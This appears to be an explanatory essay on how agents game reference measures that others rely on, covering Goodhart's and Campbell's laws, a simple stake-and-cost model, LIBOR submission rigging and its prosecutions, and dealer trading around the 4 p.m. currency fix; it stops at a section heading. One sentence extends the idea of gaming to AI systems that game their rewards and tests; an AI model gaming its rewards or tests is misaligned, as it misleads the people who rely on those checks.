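# Proxy measures that agents game when third parties rely on them

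## The agent, the measure and the people who rely on it

A reference measure is a published number or record that people other than its maker use to price, settle or decide something. Examples include interest-rate benchmarks, credit scores, bond ratings and rankings of AI models. Most are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure, such as a borrower's reliability. A proxy can work well for years while nobody has much reason to tamper with it. Problems start when someone whose income depends on the number can also change it, because changing the number is often easier than changing what it stands for.

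*Benchmark Manipulation* (Verstein, 2015) explains why such numbers exist with the example of used cars. Someone shopping for a 2013 Toyota Camry doesn't want to track down every recent Camry sale in the country, so a sensible buyer looks up the Kelley Blue Book, an American price guide that reduces the market data to one figure. Suppose, going beyond Verstein's example, that a dealer with forty Camrys could raise the guide price by $200 by reporting a few sales at inflated prices. The dealer stands to make $8,000. Other buyers who trust the guide that month also overpay, and a bank that accepts a Camry as security lends a little too much against it. The dealer never meets these people and gains nothing from their losses.

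The dealer here is the agent, meaning the person, firm or AI system that can influence the measure and gains or loses according to it. The guide's publisher is the administrator, who defines, calculates or publishes the measure. The other buyers and the bank are third parties, who rely on the measure but neither produce it nor set the agent's reward. In real cases, these roles often overlap. LIBOR, for example, was an interest rate calculated from the estimates of banks that also held contracts whose payouts depended on it.

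### Private targets and reference measures

Many of the best-known stories about bad measures involve no third party who relies on the measure. In one government employment office, managers rated the staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff responded with quick, ineffective interviews. When managers counted people placed in jobs instead, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Each of these counts was a private target, a number that an employer or funder sets for its own use in order to steer or pay someone. When a private target fails, the loss falls mainly on whoever set it, although in this case the job-seekers also got poor service. Nobody outside the office relied on the interview count for a decision such as pricing a loan, and the managers could drop it as soon as they saw the damage.

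A reference measure fails differently because people write it into contracts, regulations and statutes. Verstein argues that tampering with the proxy then becomes as profitable as tampering with reality. If someone has agreed to sell oil at a benchmark price, nudging the benchmark up raises their income just as a real fall in the world's oil supply would. The buyer pays more in either case, and so does every other buyer whose contract uses the benchmark. These buyers can't simply drop it, because their contracts name it and may run for years, and they may never find out that it was wrong.

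Whether a number is a private target or a reference measure depends on who uses it and for what, so the same number can be both at once. A test score is a private target when a school district uses it to decide what to pay a tutoring company. If parents start using the scores to choose where to buy a house, the score becomes a reference measure too, even though the test has not changed.

### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law

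Two sayings from the mid-1970s come up in nearly every discussion of this subject, and people now quote both well outside their original settings.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when, in 1971, the British authorities removed the ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel through which the big banks had fixed their interest rates. The authorities hoped to steer the growth of money and credit by more flexible means. They had equations, estimated from earlier data, that linked the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates. The equations failed almost at once. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls them "spectacularly wrong in 1972". During six months of 1973, the broad measure of money, M3, grew at an annual rate of almost 30%.

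Goodhart traced much of this to a gap in the old data. Under the cartel, the difference between banks' loan and deposit rates had stayed constant, so the data couldn't show what would happen if it changed. After 1971 the banks competed for deposits and the difference shrank. At times deposit rates exceeded loan rates, and a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. Each round trip added to M3 but had very little effect on spending in the shops. A narrower measure, M1, stayed close to what the earlier research had predicted, but officials had settled on M3 as their main index.

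Other countries had similar trouble. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns were worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets because they looked the most stable. He quotes a line attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed a law to describe the pattern, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law.

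Goodhart's original remark was about what happens to a statistical relationship when a government relies on it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when statisticians collected the data, and may disappear if those institutions change. The companies that borrowed and redeposited money in the British episode did so for the interest. They had no need to care about M3, and no one was paying them to make the money supply look large. Goodhart later gave the law a wider reading that does involve motives. He wrote that people adjust their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities who set it like to show success, so they may change their own conduct or go easy on manipulation they have noticed.

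Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, worked on the evaluation of social programmes such as job training and remedial teaching. According to his law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. He illustrated both effects with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could corrupt the statistic by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. They could also distort the justice process by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

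Campbell also compared vote counts with census figures in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions when counting votes and very few with the census, yet people in the region trusted the census and suspected the votes. He thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and a single comparison of this kind can't rule out other explanations. Still, his law includes a claim missing from Goodhart's remark, that corruption should increase the more a measure is used.

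The sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law came two decades later, from another field. In her 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the growing audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that she was discussing examination performance. McIntyre (2000) credits her, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, with restating the law "more succinctly and more generally". The generality is useful, but her version turns a regularity that tends to collapse into a measure that simply stops being good, which leaves no room for a measure that gets somewhat worse and remains worth having. In current use, Goodhart's law usually means that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded by it, which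 is closer to what Campbell and Strathern wrote than to anything about M3.

Papers differ on how far one explanation covers all the cases. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose a single mechanism in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, while Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish at least four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

### What counts as gaming

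Gaming a measure means raising or lowering it without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. Gaming a market price or rate is usually called manipulation, which may or may not be unlawful.

In an experiment in the American city of Texarkana around 1970, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, for pay that depended on how much each pupil's test scores improved. Teaching a child to read would have raised the score honestly, because the child's skill would have improved too. The contractors instead gamed the measure by teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. Most people who heard about this thought it scandalous, though the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. Drilling pupils on similar questions from other tests is harder to classify, and educators had not agreed about it when Campbell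 described the case. Some of that drilling probably teaches the subject, and some of it only teaches the test. Most real efforts to improve a measure are mixed in this way, so it usually makes more sense to ask how much of a gain is gaming than whether the gain is honest.

Error is a different problem from gaming. The Chicago census missed many young black men, but not because anyone profited from the omission. An administrator who finds such an error can often correct for it, and the correction lasts. An agent who is gaming a measure responds to a correction by looking for a way around it.

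Fraud and gaming overlap but are not the same. A dealer who invents car sales to game a price guide is also lying. A trader who buys heavily during the few minutes when an administrator is recording prices may tell no lie, since the trades are real, at real prices and with the trader's own money. Verstein argues that many manipulations involve no fraud as such, and that American courts and regulators have been wrong to push for a fraud requirement. Gaming, as defined here, also does not require a guilty mind. The definition concerns the measure and the thing measured, so it can also cover AI systems that game their rewards and tests.

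### A small model of stake and cost

A little algebra helps to show who has a reason to game a measure, how far they will go and who pays. Let s be the agent's stake, the amount the agent gains for each point the measure moves. Let g be the number of points by which the agent moves it. Moving the measure costs money or effort, and each further point costs more than the one before, because the easy opportunities go first. A simple way to write that is a total cost of c × g² ÷ 2, where a larger c means a measure that is harder to move. The agent's net gain is then:

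net gain = s × g − (c × g²) ÷ 2

At any level g, pushing slightly further brings in s per point and costs c × g per point. It pays to continue as long as s is larger than c × g, and to stop when the two are equal. So the best choice is:

g = s ÷ c

Putting that back into the first formula gives takings of s² ÷ c and costs of half that, so the agent keeps s² ÷ (2c).

Suppose the agent gains $1 million per point and c is $0.5 million. The agent does best by moving the measure 2 points, which brings in $2 million, costs $1 million and leaves $1 million. Suppose also that third parties have $100 million per point at stake on the same measure, through loans, bets or supply contracts unrelated to the agent. The table shows the results of this choice and three others, in millions of dollars.

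| Points moved | Agent collects | Agent spends | Agent keeps | Changes hands among third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 300 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 400 |

At the agent's best choice, $200 million goes to the wrong people so that one agent can keep $1 million. The third parties' $100 million per point does not appear in the formula for g. The agent would move the measure by the same 2 points if that figure were zero or if it were ten times as large, in which case $2 billion would go to the wrong people. The agent's incentive depends on its own stake, so it stays the same even as others rely more on the measure and the harm grows. A private target differs from a reference measure because few or no third parties rely on it, which would leave the last column empty or nearly empty.

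The $200 million is a transfer, not wealth destroyed. If the measure is an interest rate and the agent pushes it up, borrowers lose what lenders gain, and a firm that has borrowed and lent equal amounts at that rate neither gains nor loses. The lasting damage occurs when borrowers can't meet the higher payments, when people invest based on a wrong number, and when everyone then spends money checking figures they used to trust.

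The formulas also give a way to read Campbell's law. Other people's reliance on a measure can tempt the agent, but only indirectly, by making it easier to build up a large stake. A trader will struggle to find anyone to take the other side of a big position tied to an obscure index, but will find plenty of takers if the index is famous. Doubling the stake, s, doubles how far the agent moves the measure and quadruples what the agent keeps.

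Many scholars once thought market manipulation was hardly worth worrying about because of what it costs the manipulator. A trader who buys enough of something to raise its price has to sell it again, and selling pushes the price back down, so the trader buys high and sells low. The trader also loses the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices. In Verstein's example, a dealer might buy shares of Catamaran Corporation at $51.24 and sell them at $54.00. Anyone who bought and promptly resold would lose $2.76 a share, so a manipulator would have to move the price by about 5% to break even.

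His answer to the sceptics fits the model well. A manipulator can lose money on the trades that move a benchmark and still profit from other contracts that pay according to it. Those losses are the cost of moving the benchmark, and they can be small because an administrator typically calculates it from a small slice of the market. The leading currency benchmark takes in about 2% of the world's currency trading, which would be hopeless to corner as a whole. In the model, a low cost means a small c, and halving c doubles both the movement and the agent's net gain.

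The model leaves out a good deal, including detection and penalties. Suppose the agent expects a fixed fine if caught, however far it moves the measure. The fine then affects whether the agent games the measure at all, but not how far it moves it. In the example, the fine deters the agent only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than $1 million. A penalty that rises with each point moved reduces the movement itself, as a smaller stake would. The smooth cost curve is also a simplification, since a false report may cost almost nothing to file, however large the lie, until somebody checks it.

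The model also has only one agent, while most reference measures have several. Two agents with stakes in the same direction push the measure further than either would alone. If their stakes are equal and opposite, and each has the costs in the example, one pushes the measure up 2 points and the other pushes it down 2. The measure ends where it started, the third parties lose nothing, and each agent has spent $1 million. Either agent would be worse off if it alone stopped, because the measure would then move 2 points in its rival's favour.

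## LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a financial benchmark that represented the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another in London without putting up security. A company might borrow at 2% above LIBOR, for example, so that its payments rose and fell with the banks' borrowing costs. Lenders used it for mortgages and other consumer loans, and American cities tied contracts on their debts to it. The Wheatley Review, a British government inquiry of 2012, put the value of contracts that referred to LIBOR at $300 trillion or more. That figure counts the sums used to calculate interest, most of which never change hands.

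A New York Fed staff report credits the idea behind LIBOR to the banker Minos Zombanakis, who in 1969 arranged an $80 million loan to the Shah of Iran at a rate based on the funding costs reported by a group of banks. The banks whose reports set the rate later began to borrow heavily at LIBOR-linked rates themselves, so they had a stake in the rate long before the scandal became public.

### How the panel set the rate

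The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association, introduced the official version of LIBOR in 1986. Each working day, it asked a panel of banks at what rate they could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. Each bank had to answer without looking at the others' figures. The BBA published 150 rates a day, one for each combination of ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, from overnight to a year. The panel had sixteen banks for the dollar, the pound and the yen.

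The question was hypothetical. In the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, Lord Leggatt (2025) explains that a bank had usually received no actual offer of a loan of the right size and length that morning. The submitter, the employee who answered for the bank, had to estimate the rate from recent borrowing, prices in related markets and brokers' opinions, so two honest submitters at the same bank could have reached different figures.

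To smooth out such differences, the BBA's calculating agent ranked the sixteen submissions, dropped the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the middle eight. Suppose the submissions run from 4.20% to 4.35% in steps of one basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point. The middle eight are then 4.24% to 4.31%, and the published rate is 4.275%. If the bank at 4.25% submits 4.29% instead, it stays in the middle eight and raises the average by 4 ÷ 8, or half a basis point.

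A bank outside the middle group can move the average even more. Suppose the bank at 4.23%, one of the four lowest, submits 4.35% instead. Its new figure is among the four highest, so it still doesn't count. But the bank at 4.24% is now among the four lowest, and the bank at 4.32% replaces it in the average, which rises by a full basis point.

| What changes | Submissions that count | Published rate | Shift in basis points |
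|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.24% to 4.31% | 4.275% | 0 |
| Bank at 4.25% submits 4.29% | The same eight banks | 4.280% | +0.5 |
| Bank at 4.23% submits 4.35% | 4.25% to 4.32% | 4.285% | +1.0 |

A single bank, however extreme its figure, can shift the rate by at most one-eighth of the gap between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest of the other fifteen submissions. But Youle (2014) points out in *Essays on Libor Manipulation* that five banks acting together could move the rate as far as they liked, because trimming removes only four figures from each end.

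Half a basis point can be worth a lot of money on a large contract. In an interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum, the other pays a floating rate such as LIBOR on the same sum, and they settle the difference. Suppose a trader is due to receive three-month LIBOR on $10 billion, and the rate is set half a basis point too high. That is $500,000 a year, so one quarterly payment rises by $125,000. The other party to the swap pays the extra, and everyone else whose payments use that day's rate also pays or receives the wrong amount.

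Many of the favours that traders asked of submitters were small. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told the bank's London submitter that his desk would prefer a higher one-month dollar rate, because it was due to receive that rate on about $15 billion. The submitter had been leaning towards 4.29% and put in 4.295%. The other seven figures in the middle group were all 4.29%, so LIBOR came out at 4.29063%. On $15 billion for one month, the difference is worth a little under $8,000. The submitter lost nothing by granting the favour, so even a gain of that size was worth asking for. Far more could be at stake: Deutsche Bank calculated that on 30 September 2008 it stood to gain or lose as much as €68 million for each basis point, according to *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018).

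### Two reasons to misreport

Traders wanted the rate higher on some days and lower on others, depending on which of their contracts were about to use it. In February 2006 a Barclays trader in New York told a colleague in London that three-month LIBOR had to stay low for the next three settings, after which the submitter should "go crazy" raising it. The British regulator examined about 100 such requests at Barclays and found that the submissions were consistent with roughly 70% of them. Some submissions would have matched the requests by chance, so the figure doesn't show how often a request changed the submission.

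During the financial crisis, banks had another reason to misreport. The BBA published each bank's submission as well as the average, and a high figure made it look as if other banks were afraid to lend to that bank. On 3 September 2007, Barclays' submissions for three dollar rates were 6 to 9 basis points above the next highest bank's, and a Bloomberg columnist asked in print what lenders in the money markets knew about Barclays. That November, its submitters thought one of the dollar rates should be 5.50%. Their supervisor warned that this would put Barclays 20 basis points above the other banks, and they settled on 5.30%, the same as another bank.

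These motives could conflict. A bank that received LIBOR on more money than it paid LIBOR on would have profited from a higher rate in late 2007, when its managers wanted a low submission to make the bank look healthy. A trader also gains only if the average changes, whereas a low submission helps a bank's reputation even if trimming removes it from the average. Youle concludes that keeping individual submissions secret would remove the incentive to submit low figures to look healthy, but would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a submitter helping a trader.

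### How much manipulation the statistics show

The messages prove that traders asked for favours and often got them, but they can't show how common this was across the panel or how inaccurate LIBOR was. Official bodies at first doubted that LIBOR was being manipulated. *Libor scandal*, an archived Wikipedia article, quotes the Bank for International Settlements in March 2008 as finding no support in the data for manipulation to profit from trading positions. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund still considered dollar LIBOR accurate.

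Nobody recorded the banks' true borrowing costs, so some economists compared LIBOR with other measures of those costs. Kuo and colleagues estimated that dollar LIBOR was 10 to 30 basis points too low just after the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed, and found no clear difference at other times. But the crisis had also disrupted the markets used for comparison, and the method was too coarse to detect a trader's manipulation of half a basis point.

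Connan Snider and Thomas Youle found a way to test for trading-driven manipulation without knowing the true rate. Their study forms the first chapter of Youle's dissertation. They assume that a bank weighs what it gains from moving LIBOR against a risk of detection that grows as its submission departs from its true cost. Its best choice is then:

submission = true cost + (v ÷ 8δ) × G

Here v is what the bank gains for each point that LIBOR rises, and is negative if the bank wants a lower rate. A larger δ (delta) means that the cost of misreporting rises faster. G is the chance that the submission is among the middle eight. The formula has the same form as g = s ÷ c, the stake divided by the cost, except that averaging cuts the stake to an eighth and trimming reduces it further. A bank that wants a lower rate will lower its figure to the fourth-lowest of the other banks' figures but no further,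 because going lower adds risk without moving LIBOR. Submissions should therefore bunch at that point, with unusually few just below it.

Snider and Youle looked for this pattern by comparing sixteen banks' three-month dollar submissions from January 2005 to early 2011 with the figures a statistical model predicted from all the banks' recent submissions. About 10.5% of the predicted figures fell within one basis point below the fourth-lowest of the others, but only 7.1% of the real ones did. The gap was largest before the crisis, at 14.1% against 6.7%, and from October 2009 it disappeared within that one-basis-point range. A bank that merely wanted to stay within the pack would have no particular reason to stop at the fourth-lowest figure, so the pattern is good evidence of manipulation for trading profit. But it comes from many days pooled together, so it can't identify a false submission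 on any one day. The model's predictions also relied on submissions that may themselves have been distorted. Different groups of banks seemed to push the rate in opposite directions at the same time, which is hard to explain if there was a single cartel.

To estimate the size of the distortion, Youle built a fuller model in which each bank has to guess what the others will submit. He estimates that trading positions left dollar LIBOR largely accurate until late 2007 and then pulled it down by about 8 basis points. The strong bunching before the crisis is compatible with this estimate, because a bank may often try to move the rate and have little effect. In the earlier period the middle group typically spanned about 3.4 basis points, so a lone bank could move the rate by only about 0.4 basis points. In the months after Lehman's failure the span averaged 48 basis points, and a lone bank could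 move the rate by about 6.

Youle calculates that American municipalities, which held about $500 billion of swaps, lost $455 million from the shift. His figure depends on the model's account of how banks predict each other's behavior. It also covers only the trading motive, so his corrected rate still includes any amount by which banks lowered their estimates to look healthy.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether banks' LIBOR submissions were linked to their own financial stake in the rate. Banks didn't publish their LIBOR positions, so the researchers inferred them from share prices. If a bank's shares tended to rise when LIBOR rose, they took this as a sign that the bank gained from a higher rate. This measure of exposure predicted banks' later submissions for twelve LIBOR rates between 2001 and 2012, but the effect was small. When a bank's exposure rose by one standard deviation, its average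 submission over the next month rose by 0.07 basis points. Signs that banks understated their borrowing costs to look healthy appeared only in periods of distress. The link between exposure and submissions held until 2010 and then vanished, even among banks that regulators never punished. The researchers attribute this to the investigations that were intensifying at the time.

The researchers also estimated that manipulation added $15.39 billion to the market value of the five most heavily fined banks. Only $4.15 billion of this came from those banks' own attempts, and the rest came from other banks' attempts. Regulators fined nine banks almost $9 billion in total. The estimated gains are much less certain than the link itself. Share prices are a noisy guide to a bank's positions, though the researchers point out that noise would more likely hide a link than create one. A change of 0.07 basis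 points in one submission moves LIBOR by less than 0.01 basis points. Even for Deutsche Bank, at €68 million a basis point, that is worth about €600,000. Reaching billions requires adding up the effects across many banks, rates and years, and then translating them into share values.

An American judge was much more sceptical of a different set of estimates, which came from investors who had accused sixteen banks of conspiring for years to hold dollar LIBOR down. In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald excluded the investors' models of the suppression, found their other evidence of it too meagre, and ruled for the banks without a trial, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the law firm that represented Barclays. NatWest's lawyers, King & Spalding (2025), report that she accepted the banks' argument that such a conspiracy would have been "economically senseless". Both firms were on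 the winning side. The ruling concerned a joint scheme to look healthy, so it doesn't settle whether individual banks tilted their submissions towards their trades. There is strong evidence that they did, but no equally secure figure for how wrong LIBOR was as a result.

### What counts as a genuine estimate

Even with emails that seemed to show fraud, prosecutors had to prove that the submissions were false, which is difficult when the question the banks were answering has no single right answer.

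In 2018 an American jury convicted Connolly and another Deutsche Bank trader, Gavin Black. JD Supra's *Second Circuit's Rejection of Fraud Theory in LIBOR Manipulation Case* recounts that the bank's submitters had testified that they knew it was "wrong" to alter their figures. The government argued that there was one true rate each day, which the bank's own pricing tool produced, and that any other submission was false. In January 2022 the Second Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, disagreed and ordered acquittals, saying in a passage quoted by LexBlog that the fraud statutes "are not catch-all laws". The court reasoned that the BBA had asked at what rate a bank *could* borrow, so a submission was true, whatever the motive, if Deutsche Bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at that rate. The government had not shown that the bank couldn't have done so.

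Leggatt points out that under this test an inflated submission could never be false, because a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate. English law instead treats a submission as a statement of opinion, which is false if the submitter did not hold that opinion. A jury has to decide whether the submitter held it.

The best-known British defendant, Tom Hayes, traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. He admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades. He argued in his defence that a bank could legitimately borrow at several slightly different rates on the same morning, and that he only wanted submitters to choose whichever end of that range suited him. He described the request as "if you've got a choice between 23 and 24, set 23".

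The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission that took any account of trading advantage was not a genuine or honest answer, even if the submitter would have chosen the same figure anyway. Hayes did not dispute that he had sought an advantage, so the instruction ruled out his defence and left the jury to decide only whether he had acted dishonestly. They convicted him in August 2015. He received 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11.

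Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2019 after a jury heard directions with the same basic error. His case concerned Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro. Up to 48 banks helped set it, and the administrators dropped the highest and lowest 15% of submissions. The banks estimated what one "prime bank" would charge another. Nobody had defined a prime bank, so the estimates arguably left even more room for opinion than LIBOR's did.

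In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. Leggatt reasoned that a trading advantage gave someone a motive to misstate an opinion, but did not prove that they had done so. The jury could well have drawn that conclusion from the motive, but the judge was wrong to draw it for them. The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted each man. Leggatt also accepted that the BBA's definition did not allow banks to consider their own commercial advantage. But prosecutors had charged Hayes with conspiring to defraud by means of false or misleading submissions, not with breaking the BBA's rules.

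The judges also disagreed about whether there was a range. In 2024 the Court of Appeal had reasoned that a bank with offers between 2.50% and 2.53% would take the cheapest, so only 2.50% could be correct. Leggatt agreed for a bank that actually had those offers, but a submitter normally had none and was estimating what the bank would have been offered. Someone who honestly believes the answer lies between 2.50% and 2.53% has no reason to report the bottom of the range, and always doing so would be "irrational optimism".

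That submitter could choose 2.53% to please a trader without stating anything they believed to be false, but it would still be gaming, because LIBOR would move while the bank's borrowing costs stayed the same. If the submitter would otherwise have chosen the midpoint, 2.515%, the favour adds 1.5 basis points to the submission and, if the submission is among the middle eight, about 0.2 basis points to LIBOR. Averaging works well on honest guesses, because the high and low ones tend to cancel out, but badly when banks choose their guesses to suit similar positions. A fair test of an estimate is whether the submitter would have given the same figure if the trader's position had been reversed. A submission can fail that test even though every figure in the range was defensible, and a criminal court would still have to establish what the submitter believed. Verstein had this kind of case in mind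 when he objected to making fraud the test of manipulation.

The Supreme Court's ruling undid most of what remained of the British prosecutions. The Serious Fraud Office had charged 20 people, of whom eleven were acquitted, seven were convicted at trial and two pleaded guilty. On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five former Barclays employees, whose juries had been misdirected in the same way (Criminal Cases Review Commission, *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed*, 2026). None of the seven trial convictions now stands. Two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank, who had argued that he pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis. The court said it would give its reasons later (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026).

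### The move to SOFR and the remaining claims

LIBOR would have had problems even if every submitter had been honest. Banks were making far fewer unsecured loans to one another, and the Wheatley Review found that submissions relied increasingly on judgement rather than actual transactions. In 2013 reformers arranged for a new administrator to replace the BBA, delayed the publication of individual submissions by three months and made each bank name a person accountable for its submissions, but these changes did not revive unsecured lending between banks.

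In the United States, the main replacement for LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. The bank calculates it from actual overnight loans secured on US government debt, so a trader has no submitter to ask for a favour. Manipulating it would take real transactions in a very large market, though traders have also manipulated benchmarks calculated from trades. Secured overnight loans carry very little of the risk that a bank will fail, which LIBOR included, so contracts that switched to SOFR generally added a fixed margin to make up the difference. The last LIBOR settings ended in 2024, while Euribor remains in use, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025), a note for lawyers on the Hayes ruling.

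Lawsuits over the old rates continue, and third parties have found them hard to win. In September 2025 the Second Circuit rejected claims that banks had rigged sterling LIBOR, because the plaintiffs had not identified specific transactions on which they lost money (MLex, *Banks beat US antitrust claims over sterling Libor on appeal*, 2025). Such losses are hard to identify when traders pushed the rate up on some days and down on others, since the same investor could have gained one day and lost the next.

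The dollar case is now before the same appeals court. After 14 years, in which the banks handed over nearly 3.8 million documents, Buchwald held that the investors had not ruled out that each bank had acted alone. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, filed a brief supporting the investors in May 2026. In its summary of the brief, *AAI Corrects the Record on Use of Circumstantial Evidence* (2026), the institute argues that a jury should decide what the banks' messages meant if they can reasonably be read in more than one way.

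## The 4 p.m. currency fix and other benchmarks calculated from trades

A benchmark calculated from real trades is harder to game than LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates. A LIBOR submitter could change an estimate for free, but someone who wants to move a traded price has to buy or sell, at prices that get worse as they continue. That cost won't deter an agent with enough at stake, and it is lowest for agents who have to trade around the time of the benchmark anyway, as currency dealers did every afternoon.

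### The fix and the people who use it

Currencies trade around the clock, so the market has no closing price. Investors instead use the WM/Reuters 4 p.m. London fix, a set of exchange rates that an administrator calculates from trading around that time. The index companies MSCI and FTSE use these rates in their indices. *Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018) reports that funds with $6 trillion in assets follow indices that depend on the fix.

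The manager of an index fund aims to match the index. Suppose savers put money into an American fund that tracks world shares, and the fund needs pounds to buy British ones. The index converts pounds at the fix, so if the fund pays any other rate, its return will differ from the index's, which investors call tracking error. The manager therefore asks a dealer to sell the fund pounds at the fix, before either knows what the rate will be. Pension funds and companies without their own currency traders place such orders too. If the fix is too high, the fund overpays and its savers bear the loss. Other funds that only use the fix to value their holdings also get a wrong figure, even though they never dealt with that dealer.

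Until February 2015, the administrator used a one-minute window, from 3:59:30 to 4:00:30. Each second it took one trade from each trading platform it relied on. It then found the median buying price and the median selling price, and set the fix halfway between them. A median is the middle value of a ranked list, so one unusual trade barely affects it, but heavy buying throughout the window raises it by raising most of the prices on the list.

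For the pound against the dollar, the administrator used a single platform, run by Reuters. In Evans and colleagues' data, trading there during the fix averaged only a few hundred million pounds a day, and a single client's order could be that large.

### How a dealer profits from a fix order

Suppose a pound costs $1.6000 at 3 p.m., when a pension fund asks a dealer for £200 million at the 4 p.m. fix. Buying slowly during the afternoon hardly affects the price, but every £100 million bought inside the window raises the fix by $0.0010. The dealer buys £100 million before the window at $1.6000 and £100 million during it at $1.6010. The fix is $1.6010, and the fund pays that rate for all £200 million.

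The dealer breaks even on the pounds it bought during the window and makes $100,000 on those it bought earlier. The fund pays $200,000 more than it would have at the 3 p.m. price. The other $100,000 goes to whoever sold pounds to the dealer during the window. The table shows how the result changes with the amount the dealer buys during the window.

| Bought in the window | Fix | Dealer's profit | Extra cost to the fund |
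|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | $1.6000 | $0 | $0 |
| £50 million | $1.6005 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| £100 million | $1.6010 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| £150 million | $1.6015 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| £200 million | $1.6020 | $0 | $400,000 |

The example is a simplified version of a model by Saakvitne (2016), in *Banging the close*, a title taken from traders' slang for dealing heavily at the moment an administrator records a price. Let X be the size of the order, F the amount the dealer buys in the window, and k the rise in the fix for each pound bought there. The fix rises by k × F, and the dealer earns that much on each of the X − F pounds it bought earlier:

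profit = k × F × (X − F)

Profit is highest when F is half of X, which gives k × X² ÷ 4. Saakvitne reaches the same answer for a dealer who doesn't mind risk and can divide the day into many short periods, who should trade about half the order evenly over the day and the other half at the fix. Doubling the order quadruples the profit, just as doubling the stake quadrupled the agent's gain in the earlier model of gaming.

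### The hedging defence

The most cautious way for a dealer to deliver a promised £200 million is to buy all the pounds during the window, because the dealer then pays roughly the same rate as the client. In the table, this dealer makes no profit, yet moves the fix further than any other. So a big price move caused by one dealer's purchases isn't enough to show manipulation.

Buying early can also be prudent, especially if the order is too big for a one-minute window, but it is risky for the dealer. If bad news arrives at 3:50 p.m. and the fix comes out at $1.5990, a dealer who bought £100 million at $1.6000 loses $100,000. In the table, early buying helps the client. The fund pays $200,000 extra if the dealer buys half the order early and $400,000 extra if the dealer buys none of it early. This assumes the early purchases have no lasting effect on the price. If they push it up for the rest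 of the afternoon, the fund pays for that as well. *FX Fixes*, an article in the trade publication The Full FX, describes research that found trading before the window can cut costs by about a hundredth of a percent but can also leave the client worse off.

In *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters*, End, Haas and Leonard (2026) argue that an investigator should examine a dealer's client orders and risk management strategy before treating trades around the time a benchmark is calculated as suspicious. They add that index funds also have reason to trade then, because their contracts often require them to match the benchmark.

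The conflict of interest remains even if the dealer makes no bets of its own. *Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2020) models a dealer who buys exactly what the client wants but chooses when to buy, and the client can't see those choices. The paper cites a client who arranged to exchange $3.5 billion for pounds at the fix. The client later accused its dealer, HSBC, of pushing the rate up by buying much of the currency during the window. Agreeing on a fixed price in advance would remove the temptation, but the dealer would then bear the risk of any price change and would probably charge for it.

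For LIBOR, a fair test was whether the submitter would have given the same figure if the trader's position had been reversed. The equivalent test for the fix is whether the dealer would have traded the same way if the client's price had not depended on it, but an honest dealer would fail this test too. Promising the fix rate makes 4 p.m. the safest time to trade, whereas in Saakvitne's model a dealer paid according to the price when the order arrives spreads its trades evenly over the day. Investigators therefore need other evidence of what the dealer was trying to do, and in 2013 they began to find it in chat rooms.

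### What regulators found in the chat rooms

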